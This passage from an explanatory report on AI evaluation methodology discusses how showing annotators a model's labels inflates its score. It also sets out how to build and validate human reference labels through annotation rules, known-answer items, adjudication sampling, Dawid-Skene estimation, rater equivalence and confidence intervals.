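An annotator can label blind, mark a displayed label as correct or incorrect, or start from the model's label and correct it where it seems wrong. In the TREC study, agreement rose from 56% to 72%, which hints at how much a displayed label matters, but the topics differed, so the rise isn't a clean estimate of GPT-4o's influence.

Pawar and colleagues had two annotators mark an LLM judge's labels, and both rejected some. On whether a chatbot's response stayed relevant to the post, one annotator accepted 51% of the labels and the other accepted 73%. For signs of humanlike behaviour, such as empathy, both accepted at least 83% of the labels for every trait. The study has no blind labels for the same responses, so nobody can tell how many of the judge's labels the annotators would have chosen themselves.

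In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers chose these figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one incorrect.

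The extra work of entering a correction led participants to miss more errors but also to reject fewer correct figures, so accuracy was similar with the requirement (68%) and without it (66%). Participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of figures that broke one of the written rules. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without one. Participants who liked AI more also missed more errors, and Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers who check their own systems may do the same.

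### How assisted labels raise a model's score

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when labels made with a model's help are used as the reference in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Their 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 vaccines and community support. Annotators could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

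A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed below the excerpt as "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, and a fourth saw them already highlighted on the form. In each group, five people labelled every excerpt. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
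|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the reference with the share of the reference's labels that the model also gave. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of the group that saw the plain list of suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. The F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions.

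The majority vote gave little protection because all five annotators had seen the same suggestions. For the same reason, high agreement among assisted annotators is weak evidence that their labels are right. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels and with one another.

These results show a large influence, but not how much of it was harmful. The task was subjective, and agreement between annotators was low to moderate even before the experiment. An annotator working alone with 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. The control group applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 excerpts, while the group with the plain list applied it to 19. Without an established answer, we can't tell which count is closer to the truth.

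A much smaller comparison found little effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked an LLM's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers used the assisted method for another 160 texts.

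Each annotator made 960 decisions (24 labels per text), but two people are too few to show how annotators in general would behave. The paper doesn't report the blind agreement figure, and this task was subjective too. Suggestions also don't always save time. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

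### Two equal parsers and three references

Labelling the grammar of a sentence under a detailed guide is closer to a single-answer task. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied parsers, which are programs that identify which word each word in a sentence depends on and how, for example as its subject or object. Five students with months of training worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second corrected them. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students making corrections didn't know whether the labels came from a person or a program.

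| Starting point for the reference | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the reference that started with a student's labels, but each scored about four points higher than the other against a corrected version of its own output. Each also scored higher when the reference started with the other parser's output than when it started with the student's labels, presumably because the parsers shared some tendencies. Showing annotators one model's answers can therefore inflate a different model's score too.

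The fifth student then compared the references without knowing the source of each. When a student had approved a label that only one parser gave, the judge preferred the student-based reference about 80% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved label, the judge's preferences for the type of relation were almost evenly split. Much of the harm therefore came from students approving mistakes that only one parser made.

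Annotators make many changes when they find the suggestions poor. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), which studied how people label the situations that words describe, found that machine suggestions had only a minor influence. People partly kept and improved a suggestion in about 65% of the final annotations, and created another 17.5% from scratch.

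### Harmful deference and useful correction

A displayed answer can draw attention to evidence that the annotator missed, and this too raises agreement with the model. To separate this from harmful deference, evaluators need items with known answers. On a two-label task, showing annotators the model's labels changes its score by

change in score = a(r₁ − r₀) + (1 − a)(s₀ − s₁)

Here a is the model's true accuracy, r is the annotators' accuracy on items the model gets right, and s is their accuracy on items it gets wrong. The subscript 0 means annotators don't see the model's label, and 1 means they do. The first term measures useful correction and the second measures harmful deference.

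*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides such figures for a factual task. Crowdworkers, who could search the web, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. One group of crowdworkers worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The figures below come from the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time.

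| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% follows from the last group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. With these figures, the formula shows the AI's score against the crowdworkers' labels rising by about 15 points, from 58% to 74%. About 9 points come from useful correction and 6 or 7 from harmful deference. The crowdworkers' accuracy rose by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect that Schroeder and colleagues found therefore also appears in factual checks, at least on sentences that are hard for the AI.

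The harm seems to depend on what accompanies the verdict. When people saw only the AI's overall verdict, they were less accurate on the cases it got wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. A bare label, like the one the TREC judges saw, may therefore mislead people less than a label with an argument. Quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people using an AI fact-checker also gave the most weight to the underlying evidence.

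Jain and colleagues warned people that the AI could be wrong, but they still over-relied on it, and a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce their over-reliance. In a later round, when the crowdworkers had more practice, showing them only the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that improves a novice's labels may therefore make a skilled annotator's labels worse.

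People working unaided also did worse on the sentences that the AI got wrong, so those sentences were probably harder. Deliberately wrong answers avoid this problem with natural mistakes, because the same item can appear with a right answer for some people and a wrong one for others. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used 15 questions about science news articles, each with a prepared correct answer and a prepared incorrect one. Each of the 162 participants saw one answer to every question, and about 30% of the answers they saw were wrong.

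Participants who could read the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, while those who saw only an LLM's explanation accepted 86.5%. Together with the overall accuracy figures, these rates imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article and only about 41% with the explanation. Those who saw three relevant paragraphs caught about 81%. The people who saw explanations couldn't open the article, and an annotator who has both might catch more errors.

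Seeing a model's answers can make people more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to difficult questions, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, although the second gain could be due to chance. People tended to favour the first answer even when the second was correct.

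The most informative test would use items with known answers and, for each item, randomly assign annotators to see no label, a correct label or a wrong label. None of these experiments met all these conditions. Schroeder and colleagues had a blind group, which saw no label, but no established answers. Jain and colleagues had both a blind group and established answers but relied on mistakes the AI happened to make. The experiments with deliberate errors had no blind group.

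### Annotators who consult a model privately

An annotator may also secretly paste the item into a chatbot, and the evaluator will then wrongly treat the label as blind. If one label in five were copied from the model under test, the model in the opening example would score 85.6% instead of 82%. Labels copied from a different model would also raise the score if the two models made many of the same mistakes.

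It is hard to tell how often labellers copy a model's answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers and asks those who have collected free-text answers whether they have seen crowdworkers use LLMs, what signs suggested it, and how reliable their detection tools were. Researchers can report only the cases they notice, so the survey can't measure the true rate. Copying is even harder to notice on a direct verification task, because someone who clicks "supported" leaves no text to examine.

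Ordinary known-answer items may not reveal copying from a chatbot either, since a good chatbot will answer most of them correctly. Items on which popular chatbots make a distinctive mistake would be more useful, because an annotator who repeatedly gives the same unusual wrong answers is probably copying.

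## How can a human reference be made good enough?

A human reference is good enough when its remaining errors are too few to change the conclusion. The accuracy bounds showed that on a two-label task, a model's score differs from its true accuracy by at most the human's error rate, e. The gap between two models' scores can be off by up to 2e, if one model repeats all of the human's errors and the other repeats none. Sampling error aside, labels from an annotator who is wrong on 2% of items are good enough to show that a model with a score of 97% is right more than 90% of the time, but not that it is better than a model with a score of 95%.

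One annotator is enough when the written rule gives each item one answer, the annotator has all the evidence, the annotator labels without seeing any model's answer, and a test on items with known answers shows an error rate small enough to support the claim. People most often skip the test, and without it nobody knows the annotator's error rate, e.

### Writing the rule and the answer options

The evaluator should write the rule before anyone sees the models' answers, then try it out. Two people label 30 to 50 items separately, discuss every disagreement, and add a line to the rule wherever they read the question differently. They repeat this with new items until the remaining disagreements are slips. For a support check, the result might be:

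- Answer "supported" only if the passage backs every part of the sentence.
- Accept a rounded number if it is correct to the precision given.
- Use ordinary knowledge of words and nicknames, but no other outside facts.

The second line settles whether 1,000.3 supports 1,000, and the third settles whether a reader may take "Red Devils" to mean Manchester United.

The form needs two more options. "Both" means the item has two reasonable readings with different answers, and "cannot tell" means the annotator lacks the evidence or knowledge to decide. They need separate buttons because a "both" item needs a clearer question, while a "cannot tell" item needs a better source or an expert. Tired annotators may choose "cannot tell" to avoid work, but this can be detected because they will also choose it on easy items with known answers.

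### Marking every reasonable answer

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer even under a careful rule. For these, annotators can mark every answer they find reasonable instead of choosing one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this response-set elicitation. Annotators then directly provide the valid response sets described earlier.

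To score an LLM judge, the evaluator compares the share of people who included each option with the share of the judge's repeated answers that included it. Suppose 80% of people include "yes" and 50% include "no", while the judge includes "yes" in 90% of its answers and "no" in 30%. The judge's error on that item is (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.05, and the evaluator averages this error over all items.

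A rating form that allows only one answer can make the wrong judge look best. If people and a judge would all accept either "yes" or "no", but the people usually pick "no" and the judge usually picks "yes", the judge looks inaccurate even though they accept the same answers. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge selected by standard methods performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. They measured performance in practical uses, such as estimating how many of a system's outputs have some property. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared judges on the fluency of summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have put that estimate off by a further 28 percentage points.

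These results apply only partly to direct verification. The first version of the study used only ratings of toxic comments, and the later tasks include factual consistency but also toxicity, relevance and fluency. The first version also had only people's single choices, not their response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it. The best single-choice measure lost little until that probability reached 20% to 30%, which would be high for a factual check with a good rule. Simple agreement and kappa did worse even when the probability was low.

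The method is cheap to try, because labelling about 100 items both ways recovered most of the benefit. On a direct check, those items are also a good test of the rule. If annotators often mark two answers, the evaluator should rewrite the question before paying for more labels.

### Measuring the errors that remain

At least two people should label a random sample of the items without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Their disagreements show where the labeling rule is unclear and give a lower limit for their average error rate. Hiding items with known answers among the rest gives an estimate of that error rate.

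Known-answer items should be about as hard as the real ones and include enough of each label, since an annotator may accept nearly all true sentences and still miss many false ones. Establishing a low error rate takes many known-answer items. If an annotator gets all n right, the 95% upper confidence limit on their error rate is about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 items and 1% for 300.

An adjudicator then settles each disagreement, including those between the human and the model. As in audit-then-score, the adjudicator should see the evidence for each label, but not who gave the label. The adjudicator should also review a random sample of agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that nothing marks them as probably correct.

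Suppose a model and an annotator label 1,000 yes/no items and disagree on 100. An adjudicator reviews all 100 disagreements and a random 150 of the 900 agreements, and finds that the model and the annotator were both wrong on 3 of the 150.

| | Items | Reviewed | Model right (estimate) | Annotator right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Agreements | 900 | 150 | 882 | 882 |
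| **Total** | **1,000** | **250** | **942** | **922** |

Three errors in 150 is a rate of 2%, which implies about 18 shared errors among the 900 agreements. The model's estimated accuracy is therefore 94.2%. An evaluator who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed the shared errors and reported 96%. The estimate is rough, because this sample is compatible with an error rate from 0.7% to 5.7%, which puts the model's accuracy between about 91% and 95%.

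### Learning each annotator's error rates

When several people label every item, a majority vote gives each person's label the same weight, however careful that person is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any correct answers. The paper is about patient records, where the "true" response is often unavailable.

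For example, annotators A, B and C each label 200 sentences as supported or unsupported. All three agree on 94. A disagrees with the other two on 22, B on 42 and C on 42. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the two labels are equally common and that each of these four groups splits evenly between them. The method then needs only one accuracy figure for each annotator. In general, it estimates how often each annotator gives each wrong answer for each correct label.

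1. Start with the majority labels. A matches them on 178 of 200 sentences, and B and C each match on 158.
2. Treat those rates, 89% and 79%, as the annotators' accuracies.
3. Use the accuracies to work out how likely each label is. Where A disagrees with B and C, the odds that A is right are (0.89 / 0.11) × (0.21 / 0.79)² = 0.57, which is a probability of 36%.
4. Recalculate the accuracies with these probabilities. Each of A's 22 lone answers now counts as 0.36 of a correct answer for A and 0.64 of one for B and for C.
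5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

| Round | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Probability that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The method gives B and C less weight because they disagree with each other on 84 of the 200 sentences, and at least one of them must be wrong each time. It ends up preferring A's answer even when B and C outvote A. If the three annotators had these accuracies and made independent errors, the final labels would be right on about 190 sentences and the majority labels on about 178. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many rounds to reach the final figures here.

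*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies the same equations to language models used as annotators and recommends the method over majority voting when annotators have different error patterns. If A, B and C were equally accurate, the method would return the majority label.

The method depends on strong assumptions. Every item must have one true label. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), annotators must also behave the same way across items, so that the only property of an item that affects their answers is its true label. The key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, so one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely.

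Suppose instead that A and B both treat shared words as support. They give the same label to every sentence and are right on 80%. C reads carefully, is right on 95%, and makes errors unrelated to theirs, so C agrees with them on only 77% of sentences. The method starts from the majority label, which is always A and B's, so it estimates their accuracy at 100% and C's at 77%. Further rounds don't change these estimates. The method therefore ranks the best annotator last, and nobody could detect this from the labels alone. Adding items with known answers would reveal the mistake, because C would get about 95% of them right and A and B about 80%.

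A related method, GLAD, also accounts for item difficulty. It sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. With α = 2, an annotator is right 88% of the time when β = 1 but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. GLAD still treats errors as independent once ability and difficulty are known, so a misreading shared by two annotators causes the same problem.

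If people hold different standards, the method treats the difference as error. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the fitted model estimated that annotators had only a 50% to 61% chance of calling a safe item safe, and a 78% to 83% chance of calling an unsafe one unsafe. They may have been poor at recognising safe items, or some may have had a stricter idea of safety. The method assumes the first explanation. That assumption is usually reasonable for a direct check with a precise rule, so the method is better suited to checking citations than to judging safety.

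### How many people is the model worth?

Resnick and colleagues define a model's *rater equivalence* as the number of people in the smallest panel of human raters whose combined label scores as well as the model against the same reference. Suppose each rater is right on 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three raters is then right on 89.6% of items, and a majority vote of five on 94.2%. A model that is right on 93% is therefore better than a panel of three but worse than a panel of five.

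When no correct answers are available, the evaluator holds back one rater's labels and tests how well the model and panels of other raters predict them. Resnick and colleagues did this for three earlier studies:

| What the classifier predicted | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|
| Whether people see a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack | 7.63 |
| Whether people rate a news event as "certainly accurate" | 0.48 |
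| Which of two images people prefer, judged by votes on Reddit | 2.39 |

The news classifier performed worse than a single human rater. An evaluator could match it by asking one rater about 48% of the events and giving the average answer for the rest. The Reddit votes were a weaker measure of people's preferences than a poll of three people, although most images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

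Rater equivalence depends on how the panel combines its labels. When the Reddit panel used the raw share of votes as its prediction, the same classifier's equivalence rose from 2.39 to 11.41 because the panel's predictions got worse. Two votes out of two, for example, counted as near certainty. All three tasks concern people's opinions. On a factual check, if the reference is inaccurate, a high rater equivalence does not show that the model is accurate.

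Rater equivalence is still useful as a warning. If a model performs as well as five annotators combined, one annotator's labels can't reliably show where it is still wrong.

### Ninety-five matches out of 100

Even a perfect reference leaves sampling error. If a model matches the reference on 95 of 100 randomly chosen items, a 95% confidence interval for its match rate on all such items comes from Wilson's formula:

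(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives about 91% to 99%, but is less reliable when p is close to 1.

This interval doesn't account for human error. If the annotator is wrong on 5% of items, the model's true accuracy could be as low as 84% or as high as 100%. Labelling 500 items instead of 100 would narrow the sampling interval to about 93% to 97%, but it wouldn't reduce the annotator's error rate. The formula also assumes that items are independent, but ten sentences checked against one confusing passage provide less information than ten sentences each checked against a different passage.

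### More items or more annotators per item?

Studies seem to contradict one another on whether to spend a labeling budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends more items, because rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice each.

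Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulator to real ratings, including ratings of toxic and offensive posts, and used it to test how many ratings per item are needed to distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. For many common measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few, and with a fixed budget, as many as 100 per item could be better.

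Much of the difference comes from what each study tried to measure. Homan and colleagues treat the truth about an item as the full spread of opinion, which can't be estimated from one or two ratings. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a follow-up by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that many items with a few raters each work best for measuring accuracy against the majority vote. A measure that compares the full spread of answers needs fewer items and more than ten raters on each. About 1,000 labels can be enough if the evaluator divides them well between items and raters.

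That total may be too low when the same people label many items. A strict annotator is strict on every item, so 20 labels from one person carry less information than 20 labels from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the comparison to account for this. Their worse model had 30% of its responses altered at random. On toxicity ratings, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, detecting the difference in accuracy took at least 2,500 labels when the simulation kept the batches together, up from 500 when it didn't. Collecting one rating per comment was still the best way to use those labels. On 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, the same test took 5,000 labels, with 40 per conversation.

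All of these datasets require more judgment than a typical direct check. For a yes/no question with one correct answer, the trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items, annotators are right on 90%, errors are independent, and the limit is about 1,000 labels.

| | 1,000 items, one annotator each | 333 items, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels that are right | 90% | 97.2% |
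| Model's expected score | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Distance from its true accuracy | 9.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Sampling margin | ±2.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| Margin after correcting for known error rates | ±2.7 points | ±3.0 points |

If the evaluator reports the raw score, three annotators per item are much better than one, because human error is a bigger problem here than sampling error. If the evaluator knows the annotators' error rate and can correct for it, one label per item is slightly better. A sensible budget therefore covers one label on every item, a second on a random sample, and enough known-answer items to estimate the error rate. Extra annotators help less than the table shows if they tend to make the same mistakes.

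### When something other than a person can decide

Some labels don't need an annotator. A program can count words or compare dates, and running code on test inputs shows whether it gives the right outputs. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. These methods avoid errors caused by an annotator's fatigue or reading habits.

Tests and proof checkers can check the wrong thing. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, so code that passes may fail on others. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its premises, but a person must confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. The faulty reference formulas in FOLIO show how often translation into formal statements can go wrong.

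For other questions, evaluators can learn the correct answer later. Resnick and colleagues point to biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up for a suspected tumour, actual events for a forecast, and an investigation for a suspected fraud. Such evidence may be slow and expensive to collect, but evaluators can often obtain it for a sample, and Resnick and colleagues urge them to make every effort to do so when a correct answer exists. The sample should be random, because if doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans looked suspicious, the reference will omit the tumours that everyone missed.

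An evaluator should use one of these methods in place of a human labeler when it answers the exact question being asked and the evaluator has the resources to apply it to at least a random sample. Usually no program or later event can settle whether a passage supports a sentence, so the evaluator has to improve the human labels.

### What to disclose, and a verdict on one simple check

A reader can judge a human reference only if the evaluator publishes how it came about. The report should give:

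- the exact question, the rule for borderline cases and the permitted answers
- how many people labelled each item, and what they knew about the subject
- whether they saw any model's answer first, and whether they could use AI tools
- the full table of human and model labels, with the number of "both" and "cannot tell" answers
- the annotators' results on known-answer items, separately for each correct label
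- how many disagreements and agreements someone reviewed, and how many labels changed
- how the evaluator chose the items, with a confidence interval for the score
- each annotator's original labels, if privacy allows.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model can tell whether a passage and a sentence give the same year for an event. One annotator labels 400 randomly chosen pairs without seeing the model's answers, following a rule that covers what to do when a passage gives several years or only a decade. The model matches the annotator on 384 pairs, or 96%, with a confidence interval of 94% to 98%. To check the annotator, the evaluator has also mixed in 100 more pairs with known answers, half of them with a wrong year, without marking them as tests. The annotator gets 99 of these right, which is compatible with an annotator error rate of up to about 5.4%.

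Subtracting 5.4 points from the low end of the interval leaves about 88%. The single annotator's labels are therefore good enough to support the claim that the model is right at least 85% of the time, if the known-answer pairs are as hard as the rest. They don't show that the model is more accurate than the annotator, or better than a rival that matched the labels on 94% of pairs.

For a better estimate, the evaluator could ask a second person to review the 16 mismatches and a random 100 of the 384 matches. If the annotator was wrong on 4 of the mismatches and all 100 matches were correct, the model's estimated accuracy would be 388 out of 400, or 97%. The model and the annotator could still have made the same error on up to about 3% of the matches, or 12 pairs, which would lower the model's accuracy to 94%. Reviewing these 116 pairs would be worthwhile if the evaluator had to choose between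 this model and the rival, but not if the model only had to be 85% accurate.
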